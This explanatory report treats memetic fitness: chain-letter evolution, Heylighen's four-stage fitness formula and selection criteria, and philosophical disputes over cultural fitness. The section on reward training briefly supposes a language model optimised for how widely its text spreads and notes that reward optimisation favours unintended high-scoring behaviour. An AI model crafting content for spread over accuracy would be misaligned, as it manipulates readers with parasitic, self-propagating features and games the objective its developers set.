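# Memetic fitness: how ideas spread, and what it would mean for an AI system to optimise for spread

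## Memes, copying and selection

A meme, in the sense used here, is an idea, phrase, habit or belief that passes from one mind to another by social learning. A person who holds a meme and can pass it on is its host. Memetic fitness is the expected rate at which a meme gains hosts in a given population and setting. The term comes from an analogy with biology, where an organism's fitness concerns the offspring it leaves. Academic writers on cultural evolution use "cultural fitness" for nearly the same idea. The definition includes the population and setting because the same meme can spread differently in each. A skipping rhyme, for example, may spread quickly among the pupils of a primary school but not among the teachers.

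In the older sense of the word, a meme is something people learn from one another, such as a proverb, recipe, surgical technique or religious doctrine. Most people now use the word for joke images that internet users copy, caption and alter, which are also memes in the older sense so far as people learn them from one another. A large audience does not by itself make a meme successful. If a million people scroll past a picture and forget it, the picture has gained hardly any hosts.

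### A second kind of replicator

The biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) coined the word "meme" in *Memes*, the eleventh chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, as part of an argument about Darwinism in general. All life, he wagered, evolves through the differential survival of replicating entities, and the gene is the replicator that happens to prevail on Earth. He argued that human culture has produced another. Tunes, catch-phrases, fashions in clothing and ways of building arches pass from brain to brain by imitation, much as genes pass from body to body in sperm and eggs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* dates his most general definition of "replicator" to 1982, when he applied the word to anything in the universe that undergoes copying.

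Biologists had explained customs by looking for an advantage to the people who practise them, or to those people's genes or group. Dawkins added another possibility, that a cultural trait may have evolved as it did because this helped the trait itself get copied. His example was priestly celibacy. A gene for celibacy would ordinarily die out. But the habit of celibacy could outlast the habit of marriage among priests, without benefiting anyone's genes, if marriage took up time that an unmarried priest would spend teaching boys who have yet to choose a way of life.

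Dawkins named three properties of a successful replicator: longevity, fecundity and copying fidelity. The song "Auld Lang Syne" illustrates all three. Longevity is how long a copy lasts. The copy in Dawkins's memory would last as long as he did, and the one in his songbook probably not much longer, so he gave the lifespan of any single copy little weight. Fecundity, the rate at which copies produce further copies, matters far more, and the song has plenty of it because whole rooms of people sing it in front of children every New Year's Eve. As rough measures of spread, he suggested counting the people who whistle a tune in the street, the citations of a scientific idea, or the sales of a style of shoe. Copying fidelity is how closely each copy matches its original. "Auld Lang Syne" has stayed recognisable since Robert Burns wrote it, although nearly everyone now sings "For the sake of auld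 lang syne" where Burns wrote "For auld lang syne".

In a note to the 1989 edition, Dawkins treated the slip as a mutation and suggested that it spread because the hard consonants in "sake" carry across a noisy room. A child who does not know the words picks up the wrong version, even when most of the singers have it right, and sings it the next time. On this account, the new wording spreads because people hear it better, not because they prefer it. This is a conjecture. Dawkins proposed testing it by having a few people sing "God saves our gracious Queen" to see whether the extra "s" catches on, but he reported no such trial.

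Dawkins was also least sure about fidelity. People alter ideas when they retell them, and he admitted to having twisted a colleague's ideas for his own purposes in the same book. He responded by defining a meme as whatever all its holders have in common. Biologists who accept Darwin's theory carry different versions of it in their heads, and only the shared core is the meme. If some people believe one part and reject another, the two parts are separate memes. This keeps memes countable, but whoever counts them has to decide what the core is. Dawkins was more cautious still in the 1989 notes, where he wrote that his designs on human culture had been modest and that he was unsure whether culture really has what a Darwinian process needs.

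### What selection needs, and how a chain letter supplies it

In 1970, the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave a fairly standard account of what a Darwinian process needs. He restated it in slightly different words in 1978, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets the two versions side by side. In the later version, individuals differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals (heredity), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Lewontin was writing about organisms, but none of the three conditions refers to DNA. This is why such summaries matter when people try to extend evolutionary principles to cultural change, as *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) points out.

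Chain letters make a good test because they are written down. A luck chain letter asks its reader to copy it and send the copies on, promises good fortune to those who do, and describes what happened to some who did not. Bennett, Li and Ma (*Chain Letters and Evolutionary Histories*, 2003) studied 33 versions of one such letter that appeared between 1980 and 1995, when most people had access to photocopiers and few had e-mail.

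Variation among the 33 letters is easy to see. They have 15 different titles, 23 names for the same unlucky office employee and 25 names for the supposed author. The sum of money that one character receives ranges from $1,755 to $7,775,000.

The evidence for heredity is more interesting. Nearly all the letters were faded photocopies of typescripts. Bennett and his co-authors inferred that people photocopied a letter until it became hard to read, and then someone retyped it and made new mistakes, which later photocopies preserved. To reconstruct the descent, the researchers measured how much text two letters shared by compressing them as computer files, first separately and then together. The more text the letters share, the more space the joint file saves. The researchers built a family tree from these scores, and letters with the same peculiarity almost always fell on the same branch. On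 one branch, a general who "lost his life" became a man who "lost his wife", and further down, "his death" in the same sentence became "her death". Unfamiliar names changed most, since a typist can't notice an error in them, while the parts a letter needs to circulate did not change at all. One letter seems to have had two parents, since its text mixes features of separate branches, presumably because someone used both letters while typing.

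The third condition, difference in success, is easiest to see in a larger collection. *Chain Letter Evolution* (VanArsdale, 1998) draws on an archive that grew to more than 900 dated letters. In 1979, one version of the prevailing luck letter gained a postscript that asked the reader not to send money and not to ignore the letter, and ended with "It works". Three of the archive's seven letters of the prevailing type from 1978 and 1979 have the full postscript. So do all eight from 1980 and 1981, all 14 from 1982 and 1983, and all 138 from 1984 to 2005, counting a few that had lost some or all of the postscript but whose other wording marks them as descendants. VanArsdale concludes that the descendants of a single letter replaced millions of rivals within a few years.

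He is much less sure why. The same letter also made a change near the top, promising good luck within four days only "provided" that the reader sent the letter on. Earlier versions had promised luck to anyone who received it. Either change might have caused the extra compliance, and because people copied both together, we cannot tell from the record which one did. Anyone who studies why content spreads faces this difficulty, because a feature can become dominant just by being copied along with the feature that causes the spread.

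Lewontin's conditions have known gaps, and two of them matter for ideas. First, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, citing Godfrey-Smith, a population will evolve even when its variants leave equal numbers of offspring, provided that one variant reproduces faster. Suppose each copy of one letter yields two successors after four days, and each copy of another yields two after eight. After 24 days, the newest generation of the fast letter numbers 64 and that of the slow one eight. The luck letters told their readers to act within 96 hours. Speed is also the reason for defining memetic fitness as a rate. The second gap, which the philosopher Samir Okasha identified, is that some individuals may reproduce more and some may pass on their traits, without these being the same individuals. Suppose an anecdote with a shocking detail gets many retellings, but most people who retell it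 leave the detail out, and the few listeners who keep it seldom pass the story on. The detail then need not become more common, despite the many retellings.

### Realised and expected fitness

When one variant replaces another, it is natural to call the winner fitter. Biologists have used that word in two ways, and the difference affects whether memetic fitness explains anything. Ramsey and Pence, in *Fitness*, use the term "realised fitness" for the number of offspring an organism actually has. This number is easy to measure but explains nothing, because if "fitter" means "left more offspring", then saying that fitter organisms leave more offspring is empty. Critics have called Darwinism circular on these grounds since the nineteenth century, and the same objection applies to memes.

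Realised fitness also doesn't distinguish luck from ability. If lightning kills one of two identical twins who were equally capable of raising children, the survivor has the higher realised fitness, but natural selection did not favour her. Biologists use the term "drift" for changes in a population caused by this kind of chance, and they can tell drift from selection only if fitness means something other than the outcome.

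In the late 1970s several philosophers therefore proposed treating fitness as a propensity, like solubility. A grain of salt is soluble even if it never touches water. Likewise, an organism of a given kind in a given environment has some probability of leaving no offspring, some probability of leaving one, and so on, however many it actually leaves. The average of that distribution is its expected fitness. Ramsey and Pence list several problems with the proposal, including that the plain average sometimes predicts badly and that estimating the probabilities requires many similar organisms in similar surroundings. They consider the debate unsettled. This report relies only on the distinction between what a thing left behind and what things of its kind tend to leave.

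An invented chain letter shows how much an idea's expected spread can differ from its actual spread. Each recipient has a 6% chance of complying, and those who comply send out 20 copies. The expected number of successors per letter is 0.06 × 20, or 1.2. Because this is above one, the total grows when many letters are in circulation. Yet 94% of letters leave no successor, and a chain that starts with a single letter has about a 98% chance of eventually dying out. If fifty people each started such a chain, on average about one chain would keep growing. An observer who looked only at outcomes might attribute that chain's success to its wording, although all fifty letters had the same text.

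Good Authority's *Selection bias in the study of chain emails* describes a similar result for real messages. Researchers took a model of the same type, in which each copy produces a random number of further copies, and fitted it to the inferred family tree of one widely circulated e-mail petition. They then ran the model many times. Most runs stayed very small, and chains that small would have had virtually no chance of being noticed. The rare large runs had shapes that matched the petitions people had actually observed. Anyone who collects only famous chains is therefore studying the rare ones that happened to grow large.

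Some part of the "It works" letter's wording probably raised its expected fitness. The letter's descendants displaced millions of competitors in a few years. Realised success alone doesn't prove an advantage, since it can come from luck. But chance has less effect in large populations than in small ones, so a text with no advantage would be very unlikely to displace so many competitors. Finding out which part of the wording helped would require mailing matched versions to comparable people and counting the copies that resulted from each.

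### Reward and objectives

Experiments of that sort are slow to do on paper but quick and easy for a computer, which makes language models relevant here. A language model is a program that produces text using a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers first fit the parameters so that the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of existing writing. Many then train it further by reward. The model generates answers to a prompt, and a scoring procedure gives each answer a numerical score, or reward. The score may come from human raters, from a second model that imitates such raters, or from an automatic check such as whether a piece of code runs. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. The procedure's objective is the quantity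 it pushes upwards, which is the average reward over the prompts and the model's answers to them. Optimising an objective means searching the available alternatives for ones that score higher on it. The search favours whatever earns a high score, including things the developers never had in mind, and it can succeed without the model having any desire for reward or any knowledge that a score exists.

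This kind of training closely resembles the evolution of chain letters. Sampled answers vary, the updated parameters preserve the tendencies that succeeded, and the reward determines which answers succeed. But nobody chose what would make a chain letter succeed. VanArsdale thinks that most of the successful changes began as deliberate innovations, though the people who made them probably did not foresee why they would do well. Which changes lasted depended on how well the letters circulated. A developer, by contrast, chooses what to reward, and could choose the number of people who pass a message on. Dawkins also stressed at the end of his chapter that blind replicators have no foresight, whereas a capable model might predict which wording will spread before anyone has read it.

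## How the fitness of an idea can be calculated

The invented chain letter above had an expected 1.2 successors, which is the share of readers who comply multiplied by the number of copies each of them sends. Most ideas can fail to spread at more points than that. Someone may hear a remark without understanding it, understand it but forget it by evening, or remember it for years without mentioning it to anyone. Francis Heylighen's *What makes a meme successful?* (1998) accounts for these losses by dividing the route from one host to the next into four stages, each with its own number.

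### The four stages

Assimilation is the stage at which a person becomes a host by noticing, understanding and accepting an idea. People are more likely to notice a message that stands out from its surroundings. To understand a new idea, they have to connect it with something they already know. To accept it, they must be willing to believe it or at least take it seriously. Heylighen gives the example of a claim that little green men from Mars built your car. You would understand the claim, but you would not accept it without very strong evidence, so you would not become its host. The acceptance step suits beliefs better than it suits tunes or jokes, which people take up without believing anything.

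The next stage is retention, in which the idea stays in the host's memory. People forget most of what they see and hear within hours. Heylighen gives the example of someone who learns that the progressive liberal party won the Swaziland elections with 54% of the votes. Unless he lives in Swaziland, he will probably have forgotten it a week later. People remember an idea better if it matters to them and if they come across it often or go over it in their heads. The longer a host remembers an idea, the more chances they have to pass it on.

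At the expression stage, the idea passes from the host's memory into a form that other people can perceive. Speech and writing are the obvious forms, but a host can also express an idea unintentionally, through the way they walk or the clothes they choose. Some hosts never express an idea because they find it too dull to mention, don't know how to put it into words, or want to keep it secret. Others bring it up with everyone they meet.

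Transmission covers what happens to an idea after someone has expressed it. A manuscript may be shredded or printed in thousands of copies, and noise may drown out a radio talk that could have reached millions. Heylighen thought that successful and unsuccessful memes differ most at this stage, especially since the arrival of mass media.

### Multiplying the stages

Heylighen's formula for the fitness F of a meme is

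F = A × R × E × T

A is the proportion of encounters with the meme that end in assimilation, and R is the proportion of assimilated memes that stay in memory, so neither can exceed 1. E is the number of times a host expresses the meme. T was originally the number of copies of each expression that get through to a potential new host. In *Meme fitness*, a 2001 page on the Principia Cybernetica website, Heylighen redefined T as the number of potential new hosts an expression reaches. He suggested estimating it by multiplying the number of copies, the time each copy lasts, and the number of people who come across a copy per unit of time. Ten posters, each passed by 50 people a day for 30 days, would have a T of 15,000, although this counts a daily passer-by 30 times. E and T have no upper limit, but E is likely to be smaller than T.

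Because the four numbers multiply, a single zero makes F zero. Everyone in a family may believe and remember a secret, but if nobody tells it, it gains no new hosts. If the numbers were added instead, good scores for assimilation and retention would put F above zero even though the secret never spreads.

F is the number of holders in one generation divided by the number in the generation before, so a meme spreads only if F is above 1. Since A and R are at most 1, E or T must be above 1, though that alone is not enough.

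Two invented memes can serve as an example. Meme 1 is a joke. Of the people who come across it, 5% take it up (A = 0.05), and 40% of those still remember it when they get a chance to tell it (R = 0.4). Each of them posts it in three group chats (E = 3), each with 20 other members (T = 20). Meme 2 is a trick for remembering names. Only 2% of the people who come across it learn it (A = 0.02), but 90% of those retain it (R = 0.9), and each explains it once (E = 1), to 80 people at a meeting (T = 80).

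Joke: F = 0.05 × 0.4 × 3 × 20 = 1.2

Trick: F = 0.02 × 0.9 × 1 × 80 = 1.44

For the joke, A × R is 0.02, so a host has to reach more than 50 people to leave more than one successor, and the average host reaches 60. Doubling any of the four factors would double F, but retention of the trick can rise by a ninth at most, from 0.9 to 1, while a single broadcast could multiply T by a thousand.

The factors are averages, so multiplying them gives too low a figure whenever the people who talk most also have the largest audiences. Suppose that half the joke's hosts are talkative people who post it five times, to 35 members each time, while the other half post it once to five members. The average E is still 3 and the average T is still 20, which gives a reach of 60 people per host. But the talkative hosts reach 175 people each and the others reach five, so the true average is 90 and F is 1.8.

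### From generations to days

Epidemiologists use a similar measure called the reproduction number, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows when this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. The basic reproduction number applies when nobody is immune yet, and the effective number falls as fewer people are left who can catch the disease. The joke's F corresponds to the basic number, because the calculation assumes that hardly anyone has heard the joke.

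Researchers have long used the same mathematics for learning and infection. *Cultural and Biological Evolutionary Processes, Selection for a Trait under Complex Transmission* (Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza, 1976) models a population in which everyone is born in one state and can convert to another before adulthood. The conversion can be an unskilled person learning a skill or a healthy person catching an infection.

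Like a reproduction number, F contains no information about time. Suppose the joke completes a cycle every day because people retell it the same evening, while the trick takes a week because people pass it on at a weekly meeting. Both start with 100 hosts. In 28 days the joke goes through 28 cycles and the trick through four.

Joke: 100 × 1.2²⁸ ≈ 16,500 hosts

Trick: 100 × 1.44⁴ ≈ 430 hosts

The joke ends up with nearly forty times as many hosts, although its F is lower. A fair comparison uses growth per day, which is F^(1/d) if a cycle takes d days. The joke grows by 20% a day and the trick by about 5%. Because 1.44 is the square of 1.2, the trick grows as much in a week as the joke does in two days, so it would grow faster than the joke only if the joke's cycle were longer than three and a half days. Ideas can have very short cycles. According to a 1996 text from Ars Electronica, the Austrian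 festival of art and technology, memes need only minutes to pass from one host to the next, while genes need a generation.

Neither meme can grow like this for long, because it runs out of people. Principia Cybernetica Web therefore sets a maximum number of hosts, Nmax. At first, the number of new hosts in each cycle is proportional to the number of existing ones, and growth is exponential. It slows as the total approaches Nmax, so that the curve has the shape of an S. The usual equation for this curve, known as the logistic, gives the number of hosts N at time t as

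N(t) = Nmax / (1 + ((Nmax − N₀) / N₀) × F^(−t/d))

where N₀ is the number at the start. In a town of 20,000 people, the joke would have about 9,100 hosts after 28 days instead of 16,500, because many of the people who come across it would have it already. The trick would have about 420 instead of 430, since it is still so rare that the limit hardly matters.

The logistic curve never turns down, so it fits ideas that people keep for good but not jokes, which people tire of and stop telling. The formula for F is also vague about what happens to old hosts. A × R × E × T gives the number of new hosts per old host, which equals the ratio of successive totals only if old hosts drop out as new ones join, and many do not. A believer who wins one convert every twenty years over forty years leaves two successors, so the belief spreads. Counting converts in any single year would suggest that it was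 dying out, so for a meme that people hold this long, E has to cover the whole forty years.

### What raises each factor

Heylighen also listed selection criteria, which are properties that should help a meme at some stage. He sorted them into four families according to what does the selecting. Objective criteria concern the thing the idea is about, subjective criteria concern the person who takes it up, and intersubjective criteria concern interactions between people. Meme-centred criteria concern only the meme's internal structure.

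| Family | Criterion | What it means | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Distinctiveness | The thing is detailed or stands out | Assimilation |
| Objective | Invariance | The thing recurs, however one perceives it | Retention |
| Objective | Controllability | The thing reacts differently to different actions | Retention |
| Subjective | Novelty | The idea is new enough to attract attention | Assimilation |
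| Subjective | Simplicity | The idea takes little effort to understand | Assimilation |
| Subjective | Coherence | The idea fits what the person already knows | Assimilation, retention |
| Subjective | Utility | The person can use the idea | Mainly retention |
| Intersubjective | Group utility | The idea helps the group of its hosts to survive and grow | All four |
| Intersubjective | Authority | People respect the source | Assimilation |
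| Intersubjective | Formality | The wording is precise and unambiguous | Assimilation |
| Intersubjective | Conformity | Several members of a group reinforce the same idea | Assimilation, retention |
| Intersubjective | Expressivity | Hosts can easily put the idea into words or another shared medium | Expression |
| Intersubjective | Publicity | Hosts work to distribute the message widely | Transmission |
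| Meme-centred | Self-justification | The parts of the idea support one another | Assimilation |
| Meme-centred | Self-reinforcement | The idea prompts its host to rehearse it | Retention |
| Meme-centred | Intolerance | The idea keeps out its rivals | Retention |
| Meme-centred | Proselytism | The idea urges its host to spread it | Expression, transmission |

Several criteria in the first three families favour ideas that are accurate or useful. Something that recurs and responds to what people do is probably real, and people remember the trick for names because they keep using it. The meme-centred criteria have no such connection with accuracy or usefulness. Heylighen writes that they typically select for "selfish" or "parasitic" memes. Memes have no intentions, so these words mean only that the memes spread whether or not they benefit their hosts.

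Self-justification makes an idea easier to accept because each part seems to confirm the others. Believers in some conspiracy theories, for example, take the lack of evidence as proof of a cover-up. Self-reinforcement works through practices such as repetition, meditation and prayer, which strengthen the host's memory of the doctrine that calls for them. Intolerance helps keep rival ideas from displacing one the host already holds. A sect that forbids its members to read other sects' books raises the retention of its own teaching and lowers the assimilation of rival teachings. The luck chain letters consisted almost entirely of proselytism and gave their readers nothing they could use.

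An idea can meet criteria of both kinds, and Heylighen says that religions often mix parasitic and beneficial traits. An idea can also spread despite harming its host. In *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman asked why birth rates among Italian women fell in the nineteenth century from about five children each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* explains that a trait that lowers its holders' biological fitness can still spread if people also learn from adults other than their parents, as boys learn from celibate priests in Dawkins's example.

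The meme-centred criteria probably depend partly on how well a meme fits the people who meet it, although Heylighen claims they depend on its structure alone. An instruction to copy a letter works only on readers who understand it and feel inclined to obey, and most recipients of a chain letter probably throw it away. The same appeal might work well in one population and annoy people in another.

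A bigger problem, which Heylighen admits, is that no method exists for deriving the formula's values for A, R, E and T from how well a meme meets the criteria. He claims only that, all other things being equal, a meme that scores better on one criterion will become more numerous than one that scores worse. Researchers could test this by finding a way to measure the criterion, which he says they had already done for invariance, formality and conformity.

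In practice, changing one factor usually changes others. An appeal to pass the joke on might double E from 3 to 6 but put off so many people that A falls from 0.05 to 0.02. F would then be 0.02 × 0.4 × 6 × 20 = 0.96, and the joke would begin to die out. The list of criteria gives no way to predict whether the gain in expression or the loss in assimilation will be larger. The criteria also sometimes conflict, as Heylighen notes in *Memetic Selection Criteria* (Principia Cybernetica Web). Informal wording is often simpler and so easier to take in, but formal wording makes people more likely to understand the idea the speaker meant.

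Few people have since calculated the fitness of ideas from data. Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, noted that after about forty years of the Darwinian view of culture, journals of sociology, politics and history were not full of empirical calculations of cultural fitness. The psychologist Susan Blackmore (2010), in *Memetics does provide a useful way of understanding cultural evolution*, is more hopeful and points to studies of competing chemical terms, systems of musical notation and texts that replicate on the internet. But she agrees that no thriving science of memetics has developed.

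### Other definitions of fitness

Heylighen's formula is one of several proposed measures, and the table compares it with three others. In *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?*, Ramsey and De Block (2015) defend cultural fitness against its critics but complain that many definitions of it are imprecise. The table's entries for Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman and for the anthropologist Joseph Henrich follow Ramsey and De Block's account of them.

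| Author | What fitness is | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Heylighen | The number of memes in one generation divided by the number in the generation before | Absolute, per generation |
| Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman | The capacity of a replicating thing to replicate | A capacity, with no stated unit of time |
| Blackmore | For a melody, the ability to survive and reproduce so that people copy and store it more often than other melodies | Relative to rivals |
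| Henrich | The degree to which something in a person's head affects its own share of the population at the next point in time | Relative, per unit of time |

The definitions also differ in whether one counts copies of an idea or the people who adopt it. Blackmore adds that an idea's ability to spread should be measurable independently of how common it already is, which would answer the objection that defining fitness by spread is circular.

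Blackmore and two colleagues tried to make such a measurement. They gave children aged four to eight a set of keys that played the first four notes of Beethoven's Fifth and of three other well-known symphonies. The children could play the tunes in any order until they got bored. The researchers expected them to play the Beethoven most often, even if they did not like it best, and so give it more chances of being copied. Blackmore reports that the experiment failed entirely, because they could not find children who were old enough for the task and did not already know the music. One five-year-old, for example, said he knew all the tunes from *Peter and the Wolf*.

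Absolute and relative measures can disagree about the same idea. An equation by the geneticist George Price shows how. Henrich (2003), in *Cultural group selection, coevolutionary processes and large-scale cooperation*, sets it out for genes and calls it a very general statement about any evolutionary system:

w̄Δx̄ = Cov(w, x) + E(wΔx)

For an organism, w is the number of offspring and x indicates whether it carries a certain gene. The first term on the right, a covariance, is positive if carriers have more offspring than non-carriers. The second term is the average change in x between parent and offspring, weighted by the number of offspring (E here means an average, not expression). The two terms add up to the change in the gene's share of the population, Δx̄, multiplied by the average number of offspring, w̄.

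The equation can quantify the earlier case of an anecdote whose shocking detail gets lost in retelling. Suppose 100 people tell the anecdote with the detail and 100 tell it without. Each teller of the shocking version produces three new tellers, and each teller of the other version produces one, so w̄ is 2 and the covariance is 0.5. If every new teller kept the version they heard, the second term would be zero, and the detail's share would rise by 0.25, from 50% to 75%. But if half of those who hear the detail leave it out, the second term is −0.75, the right-hand side is −0.25, and the share falls by 0.125, to 37.5%. The number of people who tell the detail has still grown from 100 to 150, so by Heylighen's measure it has a fitness of 1.5 and is spreading, while by a relative measure like Henrich's it is declining compared with the version without it.

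## Whether ideas have a fitness at all

The formulas for fitness assume that an idea has a measurable tendency to gain hosts. Several biologists, philosophers and psychologists doubt this, and a few would rather drop the word "fitness". The philosopher Tim Lewens has suggested that students of culture might do best without cultural fitness, because he thinks their models rely on population statistics for their explanations and hardly need selection. Ramsey and De Block reply that such models still include a variant's tendency to spread through its effects on the people who adopt it. Others already call that tendency cultural fitness, so dropping the word would leave both the concept and the objections to it in place.

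### Circularity

The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson raised the charge of circularity in 1999, using the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony as an example. If we call the four notes a powerful meme only because they are common, he wrote, "we have achieved no insight". He thought natural selection is not circular because biologists can define fitness independently of what evolves. For example, they can see that a dark moth is hard to spot on dark bark before they count its offspring.

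Defining fitness as a tendency rather than the actual outcome solves part of the problem, as it does for organisms. But if researchers can discover the tendency only by seeing what became popular, the explanation is still useless in practice. A researcher has to measure the causes of spread in one place and use them to predict spread in another. Suppose she plays ten unknown tunes once to a hundred strangers and records a week later how many of them can hum each tune. She then releases the tunes in a different town. If the memorable ones spread further there, memorability explains part of their success. If they don't, she was wrong to claim that memorability helped them spread, and a circular claim could never be proved wrong like this. Blackmore's failed experiment with the musical keys was an attempt at this kind of independent measurement.

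Inferring fitness from popularity also often means crediting the wrong thing. In *Five Clarifications about Cultural Evolution*, Gabora (2011) agrees with her opponents Henrich, Boyd and Richerson that a harmful practice may spread because attractive people or successful groups happen to follow it. Biologists call it "hitchhiking" when a useless gene becomes common because it sits near a useful one. Gabora's cultural example is MSG, an additive she considers harmful, which spread along with a taste for Chinese food. The two changes to the luck letter pose the same problem because readers always copied them together.

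The philosopher Elliott Sober makes a related complaint that is harder to answer. He says nobody has explained what the fitness of ideas consists in, and we seldom understand why ideas differ in it. This was a fair description of Heylighen's criteria, which nobody could convert into numbers. But if 30% of listeners remember one tune and 5% remember another, the difference is real, and we can measure it before anyone can explain it. Wilson's objection rules out a common way of arguing about memes, but anyone who measures fitness first and predicts afterwards can still use the concept.

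### Ideas have no generations

Gabora's own objection rests on the biological definition of fitness, the number of offspring an organism has in the next generation. Biologists can speak of generations because individuals disappear for good and new ones take their place. An idea that seems dead can come back when styles change. Gabora concludes that culture has no firm line between living and dead ideas and therefore no generations, which leaves fitness undefined.

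Ramsey and De Block admit that cultural generations are hard to define, but deny that fitness needs them. Henrich's definition uses units of time instead, as biologists often do. Units of time work better than generations when animals breed several times or at very different ages. Only a measure that includes time can reflect the advantage of breeding early, or the advantage a joke has when people retell it the same evening.

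The reply works, but the researcher still has to choose an interval over which to measure fitness. A Christmas carol gains singers rapidly between November and December and loses nearly all of them by the middle of January. The number of singers hardly changes from one December to the next. All three measurements are correct, so a claim about the carol's fitness means little without a stated period.

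Gabora's dead ideas are also still hard to handle. Suppose nobody alive knows a dance until a student finds a manual in an archive and teaches it to fifty people. The number of hosts has risen from zero, and a growth rate per host can't describe that because it would require dividing by zero. Botanists have a similar difficulty with seeds that lie in the soil for years, so they count the buried seeds as well as the plants. Someone studying culture could likewise count manuals separately, each with a small chance per year of producing a host, which would take extra work but involve no contradiction.

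### Copies or adopters

It is less obvious what to count in the main tally. Gabora asks whether the fitness of the *Mona Lisa* is the number of prints, the number of people who have looked at it for at least a minute, or the number who have tried to smile like it. She thinks any answer will be somewhat arbitrary.

Ramsey and De Block discuss the same problem using a T-shirt. A designer has an idea for a shirt, keeps a few drawings of it, and saves scans on her laptop and a flash drive. A factory produces the shirt in large numbers but sells very few. Then a popular Belgian director wears it in all his interviews, and his fans buy twenty each. To add numbers to their example, suppose the factory made 10,000 shirts and 25 fans bought 500 of them. The design's success could then be 10,000, 500 or 25, depending on whether we count the shirts made, the shirts the fans bought, or the fans themselves,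 and we would still have to decide whether to count the drawings and scans.

On a strictly meme-centred view, the number of copies is what matters, and people are merely the means of making them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett captured this view when he joked that a scholar is a library's way of making another library. Ramsey and De Block object that, on this view, photocopying the drawing a hundred times a day for a year would greatly increase the design's fitness, although nothing of interest to a social scientist would have changed. They compare this to measuring the success of white foxgloves by counting flowers instead of plants, which mistakes the growth of one plant for reproduction.

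One proposal is to count one adoption per person, however many copies that person owns. A fan with twenty shirts counts once, and so does the designer who keeps back-ups of the design. Copies still matter because they can lead to new adoptions, as when a passer-by sees a shirt in the street and likes it, and they can serve as rough evidence of adoption. A person may also adopt two rival variants, such as a table-tennis player who alternates between two grips, and each variant then counts once. Where quantity matters, it can be part of the trait, so that someone who smokes twenty cigarettes a day has adopted a different habit from someone who smokes two.

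A meme-centred author has a good answer to the foxglove comparison. A stranger can learn from a photocopy after the person who made it has died, whereas a flower dies with its plant. The copies of a chain letter also carry its history, since a typist could introduce a lasting change without believing the text. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* similarly treats arrowheads as a population that people replicate by making, using and maintaining them. Small variations arise by accident or intent, and some work better than others. The shape may therefore improve over many generations of arrowheads, which a count of archers alone would not show.

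Ramsey and De Block accept that there are exceptions. Some genes get into more than the expected half of an animal's eggs or sperm, and biologists find it useful to analyse such cases at the level of the gene. Analysing ideas at the level of the meme may sometimes be equally useful. Henrich, Boyd and Richerson go further and say that the choice between memes, individuals and groups is only a matter of convenience for the modeller. But the choice matters more than that, because the number of copies and the number of adopters can move in opposite directions. If the factory prints another 10,000 shirts while five of the 25 fans lose interest, copies double and adopters fall by a fifth.

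One should count copies to study how a text changes, and adopters to find out what people believe or do. Memetic fitness as defined here concerns adopters, so it needs a test for adoption. Ramsey and De Block require a lasting effect on behaviour, which excludes most of what people glance at and forget, as well as many of the reactions that online platforms record. But someone still has to decide whether buying the shirt is enough or whether the fan has to wear it. Gabora is right that some arbitrariness remains, but much less than her list of possible measures for the *Mona Lisa* implies.

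She also gives a harder case, a couch with letter-shaped cushions whose designer took the idea from Scrabble. The couch might descend from the game, or the rack that holds a player's letters might descend from the idea of a seat. We can't test the ancestry of ideas as we can test that of organisms by comparing genomes. Ancestry matters a great deal if we want to know how many successors each host has had, though not if we only want to know what share of a town has taken up such couches. Someone who heard an idea from five friends has five possible cultural parents, and someone who relearns a forgotten recipe from her own diary is her own parent. A researcher could adopt the convention of giving each of the five friends a fifth of the credit, but their real influence may have been quite unequal.

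### Forgetting and relearning

The diary also shows a difference between ideas and genes. An animal receives its genes once and keeps them, whereas people forget ideas, replace them and learn them again. Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson (2009), in *Repeated learning makes cultural evolution unique*, argue that an idea's success therefore depends on how well it stays with a person as well as on how easily it spreads. Ramsey and De Block use "transmissibility" for the probability that a person exposed to an idea adopts it, and "stickiness" for the probability that someone who has adopted it still holds it after a given time. A gene has a stickiness of practically 1, and a parent's copy has a one-half chance of reaching each child. Ideas can have almost any combination of transmissibility and stickiness.

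Suppose that everyone in a town meets two unrelated memes once per round. A person who doesn't hold the first, a catchphrase, adopts it with probability 0.6, and a person who holds it drops it with probability 0.5. For the second, a way of tying shoelaces, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.02. If p is the share of people who hold a meme, a the probability of adoption and l the probability of loss, the share in the next round is

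p′ = p(1 − l) + (1 − p)a

The share stops changing when as many people drop the meme as adopt it, which happens at p = a / (a + l).

| Round | Catchphrase | Shoelaces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 54% | 19% |
| 5 | 55% | 39% |
| 8 | 55% | 53% |
| 9 | 55% | 57% |
| 20 | 55% | 77% |
| Long run | 55% | 83% |

After one exposure, the catchphrase has six times as many hosts as the shoelace method, but by the ninth round it has fewer. An experimenter would therefore pick the catchphrase after one exposure and the shoelace method after twenty rounds, and neither result would hold for both the first week and the long run.

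In the example, everybody meets both memes every round, whether or not anyone else holds them. More realistically, each person would meet one random other person per round and could learn only what that person knows. While both memes are rare, the catchphrase then gains 10% more hosts per round (0.6 − 0.5) and the shoelace method 8% (0.1 − 0.02). Yet the catchphrase levels off at about 17% of the town and the shoelace method at 80%. The catchphrase loses hosts so quickly that it stops growing once even a small share of the people its hosts meet already know it.

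In both versions, the ratio of adoption to loss decides which meme ends up more common. The ratio is 1.2 for the catchphrase and 5 for the shoelace method. This agrees with half of what Strimling and colleagues found, according to the abstract reprinted in Cognition and Culture's *Repeated learning makes cultural evolution unique*. When people have many opportunities to learn, a single index of success predicts which variant prevails, whether they learn from their parents, other adults or their peers.

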